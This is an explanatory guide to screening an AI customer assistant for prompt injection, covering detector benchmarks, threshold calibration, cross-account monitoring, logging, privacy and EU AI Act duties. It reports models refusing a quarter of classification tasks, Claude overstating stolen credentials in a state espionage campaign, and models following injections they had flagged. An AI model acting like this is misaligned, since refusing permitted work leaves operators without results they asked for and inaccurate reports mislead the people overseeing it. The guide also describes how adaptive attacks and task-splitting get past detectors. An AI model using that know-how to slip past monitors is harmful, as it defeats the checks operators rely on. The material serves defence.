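Some classifiers flag harmless messages because they contain words like "ignore". Li and Liu (2024) call this over-defence in *InjecGuard* and introduce the NotInject test set to measure it.

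They first ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless requests. Words that ranked much higher among the attacks became candidates. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had no real connection with attacks, which left 113. Finally, a language model wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of these words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and people checked all 339.

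The table gives results on NotInject and on harmless texts and attacks from other public collections. The detectors date from 2024, and several have newer versions.

| Detector | False positives on NotInject | False positives on other harmless texts | Attacks detected | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 73% | 97% | 0.015 s |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 43% | 14% | 49% | 0.016 s |
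| Lakera Guard | 12% | 9% | 53% | 0.71 s |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% | 0.79 s |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13% | 9% | 79% | 7.9 s |
| PIGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0.015 s |

Prompt Guard detected 97 per cent of attacks, but it also flagged nearly everything else. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for harmful content, flagged only one of the harmless sentences in NotInject but missed most attacks.

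Li and Liu originally called their classifier InjecGuard, and Li et al. (2025) later published the work under the name *PIGuard*. To find the classifier's biases, the developers fed a first version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the classifier flagged showed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing such tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

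The retraining more than reversed a rise in false positives caused by an earlier change. Adding attacks in unusual formats, such as spreadsheets and log files, had raised detection from 70 to 76 per cent but also raised false positives on NotInject from 25 to 36 per cent. After the retraining, false positives fell to 13 per cent and detection rose to 77 per cent. A standard technique for suppressing such shortcuts reduced false positives about as much but lowered detection by ten percentage points.

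The NotInject results may overstate PIGuard's improvement. The developers never trained it on the test sentences, but they wrote the new training sentences with the same language model and instructions they had used for the test. PIGuard also flagged 14 per cent of the other harmless texts. At that rate, the retailer would get about 14,000 false alarms a day, though its actual rate could be much lower or higher because those texts aren't customers' messages. Li and Liu also warn that NotInject may understate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

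Newer detectors for harmful content can make the same kind of mistake. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to four such models a little at a time and recorded the estimated probability of harm. In one example, the estimate depended mostly on the phrase "credit card details", and moving that phrase could reverse the verdict.

### Calibration on the operator's own traffic

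A score of 0.9 looks like a 90 per cent chance of an attack, but it rarely means that in operation. Lek and colleagues score a text by comparing how well two hypotheses explain it:

s = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe).

If both probabilities were exact, no other test with the same false positive rate would catch more unsafe texts than a threshold on s. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Converting s into the probability that a text is unsafe also requires the share π of unsafe texts in the traffic:

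P(unsafe | text) = σ( s + ln(π / (1 − π)) ),

where σ is the same function that converts a probe's logit into a probability.

When half the texts are unsafe, the added term is zero, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to s = 2.2. At the retailer, one input in 5,000 is an attack, so the added term is −8.5 and the same value of s gives a probability of only 0.18 per cent. An input would need a score of 0.9998 to have an even chance of being an attack. Training data usually contains a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic. About a fifth of the texts in PIGuard's training data, for example, were injections.

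Scores can be wrong even on a test set with a known mix. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by the model's reported confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share that were correct. Lek and colleagues measured an average gap of about 9 percentage points for their own model and 14 for Qwen3Guard, another detector of harmful content. It is better for an operator to use the score to rank inputs and to set the threshold from observed traffic.

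The retailer could set the threshold for one channel as follows.

1. Collect recent inputs from that channel, including busy days such as sales and product recalls.
2. Run the detector on them, have staff read the inputs with the highest scores, and remove any attacks. Attacks left in the sample would push the threshold too high.
3. Choose the false positive rate that the staff can handle, and find the score that this share of the harmless inputs exceeds. For a rate of 0.05 per cent and 20,000 harmless inputs, the threshold lies just below the tenth-highest score.
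4. Measure the detection rate at this threshold on a separate set of attacks. If it is too low, the retailer needs another detector for the channel or a different check.
5. Score new traffic for a week or two without blocking anything, and compare the number of alarms with the forecast.

The sample has to be large because the target rate is small. With only ten harmless inputs above the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.09 per cent. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless texts, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 per cent confidence). A detector that raises none on NotInject's 339 sentences could therefore still have a rate as high as 0.9 per cent, or about 900 false alarms a day at the retailer.

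The developer of *PIGuard onnx*, a converted copy of PIGuard, recommends blocking at a score of 0.9 because the default of 0.5 stops too much harmless text. The higher threshold suits the developer's test data but may not suit the retailer's, so neither value is a substitute for testing on the retailer's own data.

The threshold also needs rechecking as attacks change. Chen and colleagues dated the injections they collected and sorted them by type, aim and position on the page. They found 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and another 133 by late September 2026. The detection rate can therefore fall while the false positive rate stays the same, and a count of alarms won't show the drop in detection.

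### Delay and running costs

PIGuard took 15 milliseconds per text, which no customer would notice, while GPT-4o took almost eight seconds. Chen and colleagues' detector takes 0.08 to 0.21 seconds per web page on one graphics processor, depending on the page's format, and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages. The leading general models they tested cost between $18.95 and $180.61 per 1,000 pages. If the retailer's inputs were as long as those pages, checking all 100,000 would cost about $18 a day with Chen and colleagues' detector and roughly $1,900 to $18,000 a day with the general models.

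The software can avoid some of the delay by starting the assistant and the detector together and holding back the reply and any tool call until the detector has finished. The detector then adds to a customer's wait only if it is slower than the assistant. Sending only doubtful inputs to an expensive judge, as in a cascade, reduces the bill, but the customers who sent those inputs wait longest.

### Why published rates may not carry over

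Detectors usually do best on texts that resemble their training data. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, tested nine published detectors on material that the detectors' developers had not prepared. All nine had near-perfect rates in their developers' own tests. MUZZLE is an automated attacker for web agents. It plants text on pages in a test environment, monitors how the agent reacts and revises the text after a failure. The test set contained 109 records of what agents had seen in the browser on clean pages and 817 records with an injection.

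Protect AI's second classifier flagged 98.2 per cent of the clean records and 89.5 per cent of the injected ones. Its alarms were therefore, if anything, weak evidence that a page was clean. Its predecessor flagged nothing. DataSentinel caught 32 per cent of injections with 5.5 per cent false positives, Prompt Guard caught 22.5 per cent with 1.8 per cent, and Llama Guard 4 caught 14 per cent with no false positives. At DataSentinel's rates, the retailer would catch six of its 20 attacks and receive about 5,500 false alarms.

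The length of the records may explain part of this. Syros and colleagues had to run Protect AI's classifiers on them in pieces, and each piece is another chance of a false alarm. Llama Guard 4's detection rate rose from 14 to 60 per cent when it was given only the planted text, which suggests that the rest of the page had made the attacks harder to detect. But DataSentinel's rate fell from 32 to 1 per cent, so length can't be the whole explanation.

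The test is limited because its 817 injected records came from only 31 originals, and its 109 clean records are too few to distinguish a false positive rate of zero from one of nearly 3 per cent. Four of the nine detectors also belong to the Llama Guard family, which screens for harmful content and wasn't designed mainly to detect injections. The results are still a strong reason not to buy a detector for web pages on the basis of its developer's figures.

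Chen and colleagues, most of them at the search company Perplexity, built a much larger test from real traffic. They started with about 1.15 million pages that a working browser agent had read and that had either been flagged by a classifier or matched a list of suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three language models vote twice on each page and kept the 5.3 per cent that received at least four of six votes for an injection. Most of the suspicious pages were evidently false alarms, though this figure doesn't measure the classifier's precision because the pages also include phrase matches.

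The finished set has 38,675 pairs of pages, of which 32,187 contain injections from live websites. The others come from an earlier test set. Each pair consists of a page with an injection and the same page without it, so a detector can't succeed by learning differences in subject or layout. The researchers rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy and left the injection unchanged. Every page exists as HTML, as Markdown, as an accessibility tree (the structured outline that screen readers use) and as a screenshot.

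They tested 16 existing models and their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 9,175 pairs. The table shows some of the results, with F1 followed by the false positive rate in each cell. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the detection rate.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 / 1.4% | 93.3 / 7.4% | 93.0 / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 / 14.3% | 91.3 / 15.1% | 91.6 / 13.8% |
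| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 / 22.7% | 90.1 / 19.2% | 90.7 / 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 / 25.3% | 89.5 / 21.0% | 87.4 / 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 / 4.0% | 84.9 / 3.8% | 84.4 / 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 / 66.9% | 71.8 / 68.7% | 72.6 / 71.1% |

An F1 above 90 in this test depends partly on half the pages containing an attack. On HTML, GPT-6 Astra's precision in the test is about 87 per cent. With the same detection and false positive rates at the retailer, where attacks are much rarer, it would be 0.13 per cent. The false positives in the test occurred even though the models had been instructed to prefer "safe" unless malicious intent was clear.

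Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify a quarter or more of the pages. On HTML, its false positive rate was 6.5 per cent on the pages it classified, but 23.6 per cent if refusals count as alarms. Software that uses a model as a judge needs a rule for handling refusals, and the operator should include them when measuring false alarms.

The page format affects which attacks a model detects. Detection on Markdown fell by only 4 points for open commands to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for subtler attacks, such as giving the agent a new role. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74 per cent of attacks in its best format and 88 per cent when an alarm in any of the three text formats counted. But counting alarms from every format also adds false alarms, and the model's false alarm rate was already 35 per cent on the accessibility tree alone. Screenshots were even harder for some models. For example,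 GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78 on its best text format to 38 on screenshots. A retailer that receives photographs and scanned letters has to test those separately.

The set also covers dozens of languages, and in 24 per cent of pairs the injection and the page share no language. But 89 per cent of the injections are at least partly in English, and Chen and colleagues give no detection rates by language. A retailer with customers in Poland or Japan has to measure those rates itself.

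BrowseSafe-Guard's lead warrants some caution because the model was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection and the others were not. The researchers' method of finding injections also favours detectors in general, because it left out any attack that escaped both the original classifier and the phrase list, or that the voting models failed to recognise.

Even BrowseSafe-Guard raised enough false alarms to reduce the number of tasks an agent completed. When it screened Markdown pages for an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 6.9 per cent of the clean ones, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9 to 91.2 per cent.

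### Recognising an injection and resisting it

An assistant that recognises injections well can still follow them, so using one may not save an operator the cost of a detector. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models, each of which classified a page in one call and worked on a user's task with the same page in a separate call. Models followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74 per cent) the same model had flagged the page.

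Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20 per cent of pages and Claude Opus 5.5 on 16 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same F1 as detectors, so F1 would not have predicted the difference between them.

The language model that judged the results counted the assistant as having "followed" an injected instruction if it moved towards it at all, even through a change of tone or a failed attempt. In another experiment, which counted only attacks that achieved the attacker's whole goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only 2 per cent of tasks. The 20 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of such pages would cost the retailer money, but it does show that the retailer can't rely on the assistant to resist injections it can recognise. To make use of that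 recognition, the software has to request a verdict in a separate call and enforce it before the assistant can issue a refund.

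## Monitoring across conversations and responding to alerts

The detectors described so far classify a single input or, for Anthropic's exchange classifier, a single conversation. An attacker can evade them by spreading an attack over inputs that each look harmless or nearly harmless.

Some attacks build up over several turns. A customer might first get the retailer's assistant to agree that loyal customers deserve exceptions, then that skipping a return is a small exception, and ask for the refund only in the sixth message. A detector that checks the sixth message alone processes only an ordinary refund request. The detector can score the whole conversation after every message, but unless it saves its earlier calculations, it has to reprocess all the earlier messages each time. For 20 messages of equal length, that means processing the equivalent of 210 messages.

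Other attackers repeat one request in many wordings, each scoring just below the threshold. A detector without memory treats every attempt as the first.

A harmful project can also consist entirely of requests that honest people make. Someone who plans to impersonate the retailer might ask in one conversation how its refund emails are worded, in another which details customers have to confirm, and in a third for a friendly reminder to a customer who hasn't replied.

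### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a project split up in this way. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

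The attackers had written software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It does not disclose which measurement triggered the alert or how long the group had been active by then. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

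The account records also showed that the group, at its peak, sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could have typed. The accounts fed in far more data than Claude wrote back, so the model was evidently sorting stolen material. From patterns like these, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself.

Claude often overstated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The tools' output is therefore better evidence than the model's own reports, which would have led an investigator to count break-ins that never happened.

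The case is a good argument for monitoring accounts, but a limited one because some intrusions had succeeded before the alert. A group that worked more slowly and used more accounts might have avoided detection for longer. The evidence also comes from Anthropic alone, which can observe only the use of its own models.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, put GTG-1002 in context. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored the risk of each account as a whole. The score is the sum of the threat posed by the person (T), the model's contribution to the harm (C) and the actual or potential impact (I). Security teams often multiply such factors instead, which gives a score of zero whenever one factor is zero. If an account has spent a week trying and failing to extract refunds from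 a retailer, multiplying would give it a risk of zero if impact included only actual losses, although the retailer would want to catch it at this stage. T + C + I would still be above zero. The drawback is that the sum does not estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30, and the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.27). GTG-1002 stood out because its software chained the techniques into a complete operation.

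Scores also varied with the type of action. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move between machines inside a network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. However, Guru and colleagues designed the score themselves and studied only banned accounts, so their data can't be used to estimate how many honest security testers would score similarly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals, and that anyone can download software that does much of the same job.

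### What to log

An operator can find such patterns only in records it has already kept. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and every call to a tool or API. OWASP gives a longer list of what to log, most of which applies to the retailer's assistant.

| Record | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, account, session and channel | Which inputs belong together |
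| Full input and output, with the original of any attachment | What the customer asked for and what the model received |
| Detector scores, including those below the threshold | Who keeps coming close, and what a different threshold would have caught |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and detectors | Whether an update caused a sudden change in the number of alerts |
| Identifier and hash of each retrieved page | Which page contained a planted instruction |
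| Tool calls, with their arguments, any approval and the result | What the assistant did or tried to do |
| Notes saved to memory, with their source | Which later conversations a false note may have affected |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. It changes if anyone alters the text, so it shows which version of a page the assistant read.

OWASP also suggests logging the reasoning that some models write before they answer, but warns that this reasoning is just more output and may not reflect the computation that led to the action. Staff should reconstruct an incident from inputs, outputs and actions.

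Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because, as David C points out, an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so detecting failed calls could expose it early. An outsider doesn't know what the retailer's tools are called or which limits apply. For example, an attacker might plant a command on a product page asking for a $400 refund, which the order system refuses because the item cost $60. The log now contains the amount, the refusal and the page, even though nobody has lost money or complained. If staff check the log that day, they may remove the page before the attacker works out the limit.

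Most failed calls are harmless and happen because a customer mistypes an order number or the courier's service breaks down. A useful log therefore includes the reason for each failure. *Collecting and using log data*, from the Finnish communications authority Traficom, lists the success of an attempted action and the cause of any failure among the contents of an adequate log. The retailer can then ignore timeouts and count refusals, such as refused attempts to refund someone else's order.

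The monitoring system should count refusals by document as well as by account. A command on a product page may cause one refusal for each of 15 customers. None of these accounts would look suspicious alone, but a count by document would show 15 refusals linked to the same page.

### Patterns over sessions and accounts

From these records, the retailer's software can compute several patterns every hour or every day:

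- near-misses from one account, device or delivery address
- almost identical text from several accounts
- refused tool calls, by account and by document
- requests per minute, and hours of activity without a break
- refunds proposed soon after the assistant has read outside material
- sudden departures from an account's own history.

Near-misses show how weak evidence adds up. In the earlier example, a message with a score of 0.9 (s = 2.2) had only a 0.18 per cent chance of being an attack. Now suppose that one account in 5,000 belongs to an attacker, so π = 1/5,000. If each message provides independent evidence, the log-odds that this account is one of them are

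ln(π / (1 − π)) + Σ sᵢ,

where the sum runs over the account's messages. Four messages with a score of 0.9 give −8.5 + 4 × 2.2 = 0.3, or a probability of about 57 per cent. None of the four would have justified an alert by itself.

But the evidence is rarely independent. If the customer with the leaking kettle writes four times about the message she wants ignored, the detector may make the same mistake four times, and the formula will count each mistake as independent evidence. The retailer therefore has to use its own traffic to set the threshold for accounts, as it does for single inputs.

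A plain sum also lets an attacker prepare the ground, because harmless messages have negative values of s and a long friendly history would offset the attack. Engineers who monitor factory processes avoid this problem with a cumulative sum that cannot fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ).

Months of polite questions then do not make a user's later messages less suspect. The attacker can still mix harmless messages in with his attempts, but this slows him down and leaves more records.

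Monitoring across conversations depends on grouping inputs correctly, as OWASP acknowledges. An attacker who spreads attempts evenly over ten accounts leaves only a tenth of the near-misses on each. Grouping accounts by device or delivery address links some of them, but it also groups together members of a family or everyone in an office.

### Choosing a response

OWASP recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of alert, based on how certain the detection is and how much harm could follow. If both are low, a log entry may be enough.

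Blocking the input is quick and needs no staff, so it is the obvious choice for a clear attack on a tool that pays out money. But every false alarm turns away an honest customer. The attacker also learns that this wording failed and can try another. A vague error message gives the attacker less information but also prevents honest customers from correcting the problem.

The assistant can often answer without its more dangerous tools. For the customer who attached the toaster letter, the software would disable refunds for the rest of the session, but the assistant could still look up his order, which is safe enough, and tell him when his replacement will arrive. A false alarm would then do little harm. Disabling tools does not protect customers from a fake helpline number, because the harm comes from the answer itself.

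Asking the user to confirm an action works when the attack goes against the user's wishes. If hidden text tells an assistant to forward someone's email, the owner will probably refuse. Confirmation works badly for refunds, because an attacker who typed the request will approve it, and a customer may also approve an undeserved refund prompted by planted text. The confirmation also has to show the recipient and amount from the tool call itself, because an injection could influence a description written by the model.

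A trained employee can consider context that no detector has, such as the seller's reputation or a phone call from the day before. But human review is expensive and slow, and when precision is low, reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms. An agent may continue to act while its case waits in the queue, so the software should hold the disputed action before sending it for review.

Slowing an account down gives staff more time to respond. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about a week at one per minute. But OWASP also estimates that attacks such as prompt injection may need only dozens to hundreds of inputs, and 100 attempts at that speed take an hour and 40 minutes. To stretch them over a week, the retailer would have to allow only one message every 100 minutes, which no honest customer would accept. It makes more sense to limit only accounts that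 already look suspicious this way.

Suspending the account stops the attacker until he opens another one, but the account may belong to a victim. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Revoking the key was necessary, but the company needed a warning and a replacement rather than an accusation. The retailer can similarly end a suspicious session, ask the customer to sign in again, and suspend the account only if the attempts continue.

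Some attacks also call for a report to affected customers, the model's supplier or the police, which may protect people the retailer cannot reach. But a mistaken report can harm an innocent person, so staff should check the evidence first and share only the personal data the recipient needs. If an attack exposes customers' data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally requires a report to the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovery.

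The response to an alert should work even if the assistant doesn't follow instructions. A message telling a hijacked agent to stop only adds text to its prompt, which the agent may ignore. OWASP therefore recommends that operators contain an agent from outside, for instance by revoking its credentials or isolating its session. At the retailer, operators would withdraw the assistant's access to the refund service.

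### One alert from flag to closure

The detector for attachments flags the toaster letter. The software logs the score and disables refunds for the session, but still lets the assistant look up the delivery date, so the customer gets his answer. According to the log, the assistant had also proposed a full refund. The alert gets a higher priority because the customer had asked only about delivery.

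Half an hour later, an employee reads the original letter, the extracted text and the customer's question side by side. She confirms that the letter contains an instruction to the assistant. She can't yet tell who wrote it, so she leaves the customer's account alone.

She then searches the past 90 days of logs for similar sentences and finds 11 letters from 11 customers, with different addresses and payment cards. Nine of the letters had scored below the threshold, and two of those had led to refunds. All the customers had bought from the same seller, who owed each of them a replacement. This explains the motive, because each refund the retailer pays saves the seller the cost of a toaster.

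The retailer holds the seller's payments and asks for an explanation. It takes no action against the customers. Staff also exempt the relevant logs from routine deletion, search the assistant's memory for notes based on the letters, and find none.

As a stopgap, they add a rule that holds any refund if an attachment mentions waiving the return. By Wednesday evening the rule has raised four alerts, all false alarms. It held refunds to customers of another seller, which had a batch of leaking kettles and really had told its customers to keep them.

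Staff release the refunds, apologise, and delete the alerts from the four customers' histories so the alerts won't count as near-misses later. They add the letters to the sample of harmless attachments and change the rule so that it holds a refund only if the seller has recorded no such offer in the order system. When they run the new rule on the logged inputs, it still catches all 11 toaster letters and none of the kettle letters.

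The case stays open for two weeks because more letters may arrive. The employee then closes it with a note recording the cause, the two refunds lost, the four customers affected by the false alarm, and the change to the rule.

### The cost to privacy

The search through 90 days of letters was possible because the retailer had kept its customers' correspondence. Those logs contain addresses, complaints and bank details, and sometimes unexpected information, such as a medical reason for returning a mattress. *Accounting*, a page of the British Ministry of Justice's security guidance for its own systems, warns that logs can contain sensitive data by accident and need protection comparable to that of the original system.

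Disk space hardly limits what the retailer can keep. If an input and its answer total ten kilobytes, a year of full text takes up about 365 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The retailer has to decide what to keep based on what staff need. The GDPR requires organisations to restrict personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, and Traficom points out that this applies to logs too.

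Security advice conflicts somewhat on how much to log. David C suggests that operators may need the model's full input, while OWASP recommends logging only identifiers and hashes for retrieved text, because data can leak from a log of everything the model read. The retailer can log just a hash of each product page, provided that it keeps old versions of the pages so staff can still read the text the hash refers to. It needs to log customers' messages in full, because staff can't investigate a message without a copy and no other copy exists.

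Retention rules also differ, with some setting a maximum period and others a minimum. The Ministry of Justice sets a default maximum of two years for security logs. Switzerland requires federal bodies to keep logs of their automated processing of personal data for at least one year, according to a recommendation by its data protection commissioner, the FDPIC. Neither rule binds a private retailer, but planted instructions often stay on web pages for months, so two weeks of logs would rarely show when an attack began. The retailer might keep full text for 90 days, scores and tool calls for a year, and the evidence in an open case until it closes.

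Who can access the logs matters as much as how long they are kept. The Swiss rule requires federal bodies to store logs separately from the system that processes the data and to restrict who may read them. Reviewers at the retailer can work with masked names until they need to contact someone, and the software can record every search they make. The assistant should have no access to the logs, because an injection could make it reveal other customers' messages or delete the record of the attack.

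Protecting records from tampering is harder than usual because a model can give different answers to the same input, so OWASP notes that a digital signature on the answer alone proves little. The signature should cover the input, model version and output together, with a time stamp from an independent service so that whoever holds the signing key can't backdate a record.

Staff can spot general trends without reading individual conversations. A model can summarise each conversation without names or order numbers, and software can group similar summaries and display a group only if it includes, say, at least 20 accounts. A sudden rise in questions about an unfamiliar helpline would stand out. But the minimum also hides an attacker with only one account. Guru and colleagues needed a summary of each banned account and anonymised the data only for publication. Group summaries can therefore reduce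 how often staff open personal records, but investigators still need those records after an alert.

### Guidance and legal duties

OWASP's voluntary guide lists general controls against input attacks, including monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, controlling access to the model, and detecting suspicious series of inputs.

The European standards organisation ETSI published a specification for AI security, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and has since developed it into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The twelfth of the 13 principles in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) is to monitor the system's behaviour. The specification grew out of a British government code of practice, which under the same principle requires operators to log system and user actions and recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches. ETSI adopted the standard on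 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

In Japan, AIST's guideline recommends a monitoring system outside the model. The communications and economy ministries' *AI Guidelines for Business*, first published in 2024, recommend that companies keep logs of inputs and outputs within reasonable limits. They also recommend choosing the logging method, frequency and retention period to help find the causes of accidents and prevent recurrences. Neither guideline is legally binding.

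The relevant duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 15 | Provider | Take suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err |
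| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to its instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 15's description of manipulated inputs seems broad enough to include prompt injection, though it does not use the term. OWASP reads Article 12 as calling for several years of records, but the Act's explicit minimum for logs is six months (Articles 19 and 26).

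These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The new date covers the first three sections of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and all four articles are in those sections. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The system that sorts job applications would come under the 2027 date, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An assistant that answers customers and issues refunds probably isn't high-risk.

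Privacy law applies to both systems now. The amended AI Act (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, 2026) leaves EU law on personal data in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

### Records for an assessor

A written monitoring policy is weak evidence that anyone monitors the system. Someone judging whether the retailer's monitoring is adequate should ask for:

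- the list of input channels, with the date of the last check and the monitor on each
- a few complete log entries, chosen by the assessor, that trace an input through to the resulting action, including a failed tool call
- the threshold for each channel and account pattern, with the traffic sample used to set it
- a register of all alerts from the past three months, with response times and outcomes
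- the full files on one confirmed attack and one false alarm, including what the retailer did for the customers affected
- the dates of changes to the model, system prompt and detectors, to compare with the number of alerts
- the retention schedule, and a search for an old entry that staff should have deleted
- the names of everyone who can read the logs, and a record of who has done so
- the result of the last drill in which staff had to cut off the assistant's access to refunds, with the time it took.

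## Testing the screen against attackers who adapt

Suppose the retailer has chosen a detector for attachments and set its threshold on its own traffic. To estimate how many attacks will get through, it needs a test in which the attacker can try again after being caught, because a dishonest seller whose letter is flagged can write another one. Counting how many attacks the detector flags in a published collection doesn't test this, because those attacks stay the same after they are caught. The detector's developers could also have used the same collection to build the detector.

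### What a fixed list measures

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a detector's score depends on training with texts similar to those in the test. Fomin used 18 public datasets to train probes that recognise attacks from the activations of four language models. In the usual test, developers mix all the datasets, train on one part and test on the rest, so the detector has already trained on the same kinds of text. Fomin also ran a stricter test that kept one whole dataset out of training and used it only for testing.

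The results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. AUC was 8 to 16.5 percentage points higher in the usual test than in the stricter one. One likely reason is that datasets have recognisable styles and formats. A classifier could identify which dataset a text came from with 96.6 per cent accuracy. If one dataset contains mostly attacks and another only harmless requests, a detector can score well by recognising the dataset.

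An operator who has only fixed lists of attacks can still run a strict test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that sets the threshold for a low false positive rate, removes duplicates across datasets and leaves out one dataset at a time. This gives a fairer estimate of how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks, but the attacks still don't adapt to it.

That remains true even if the attackers were adapting when they wrote the attacks. Munirathinam's phrase rules caught nearly all the hostile emails in LLMail-Inject. Those emails came from a public challenge, which Abdelnabi, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMail-Inject* as an adaptive contest against a simulated email assistant. The contestants were trying to beat that assistant's defences and had no reason to avoid Munirathinam's rules.

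Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses, which *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, and an "iterative-adaptive" attacker refines an attack by repeatedly querying the target. A demanding test gives the attacker both advantages and enough time to use them. At the retailer, the testers would know which detector scans the attachments, learn after each letter whether the assistant issued a refund, and have hundreds of attempts.

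### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reported testing 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90 per cent against most of the 12. They later published the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

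All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the system's response to each, keeps the most promising ones and uses them to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues automated this in three ways:

- Gradient methods calculate how small changes to a text would affect the model's output, which requires access to the model's internals.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work.
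- Search keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model rewrite some of them.

They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand for $20,000 in prizes.

Six of the 12 defences try to make the model more resistant. Three change the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the outside material, and three train the model on known attacks. On AgentDojo, two of the prompt-based defences had held fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1 per cent, but the search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. The best attacks on the other three defences succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

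The other six defences are screens that an operator might place around a model. Four are detectors: Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's proprietary Model Armor. The other two, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on a secret. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark. The search had up to 800 attempts per scenario, and the last column counts only the scenarios where it succeeded.

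| Screen | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a screen. Nasr and colleagues are unsure whether any of the detectors would still offer resistance at a practical false positive rate. Many of the successful texts contained no obvious attempt to override the user's request, so a detector could have caught them only by flagging more harmless text. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

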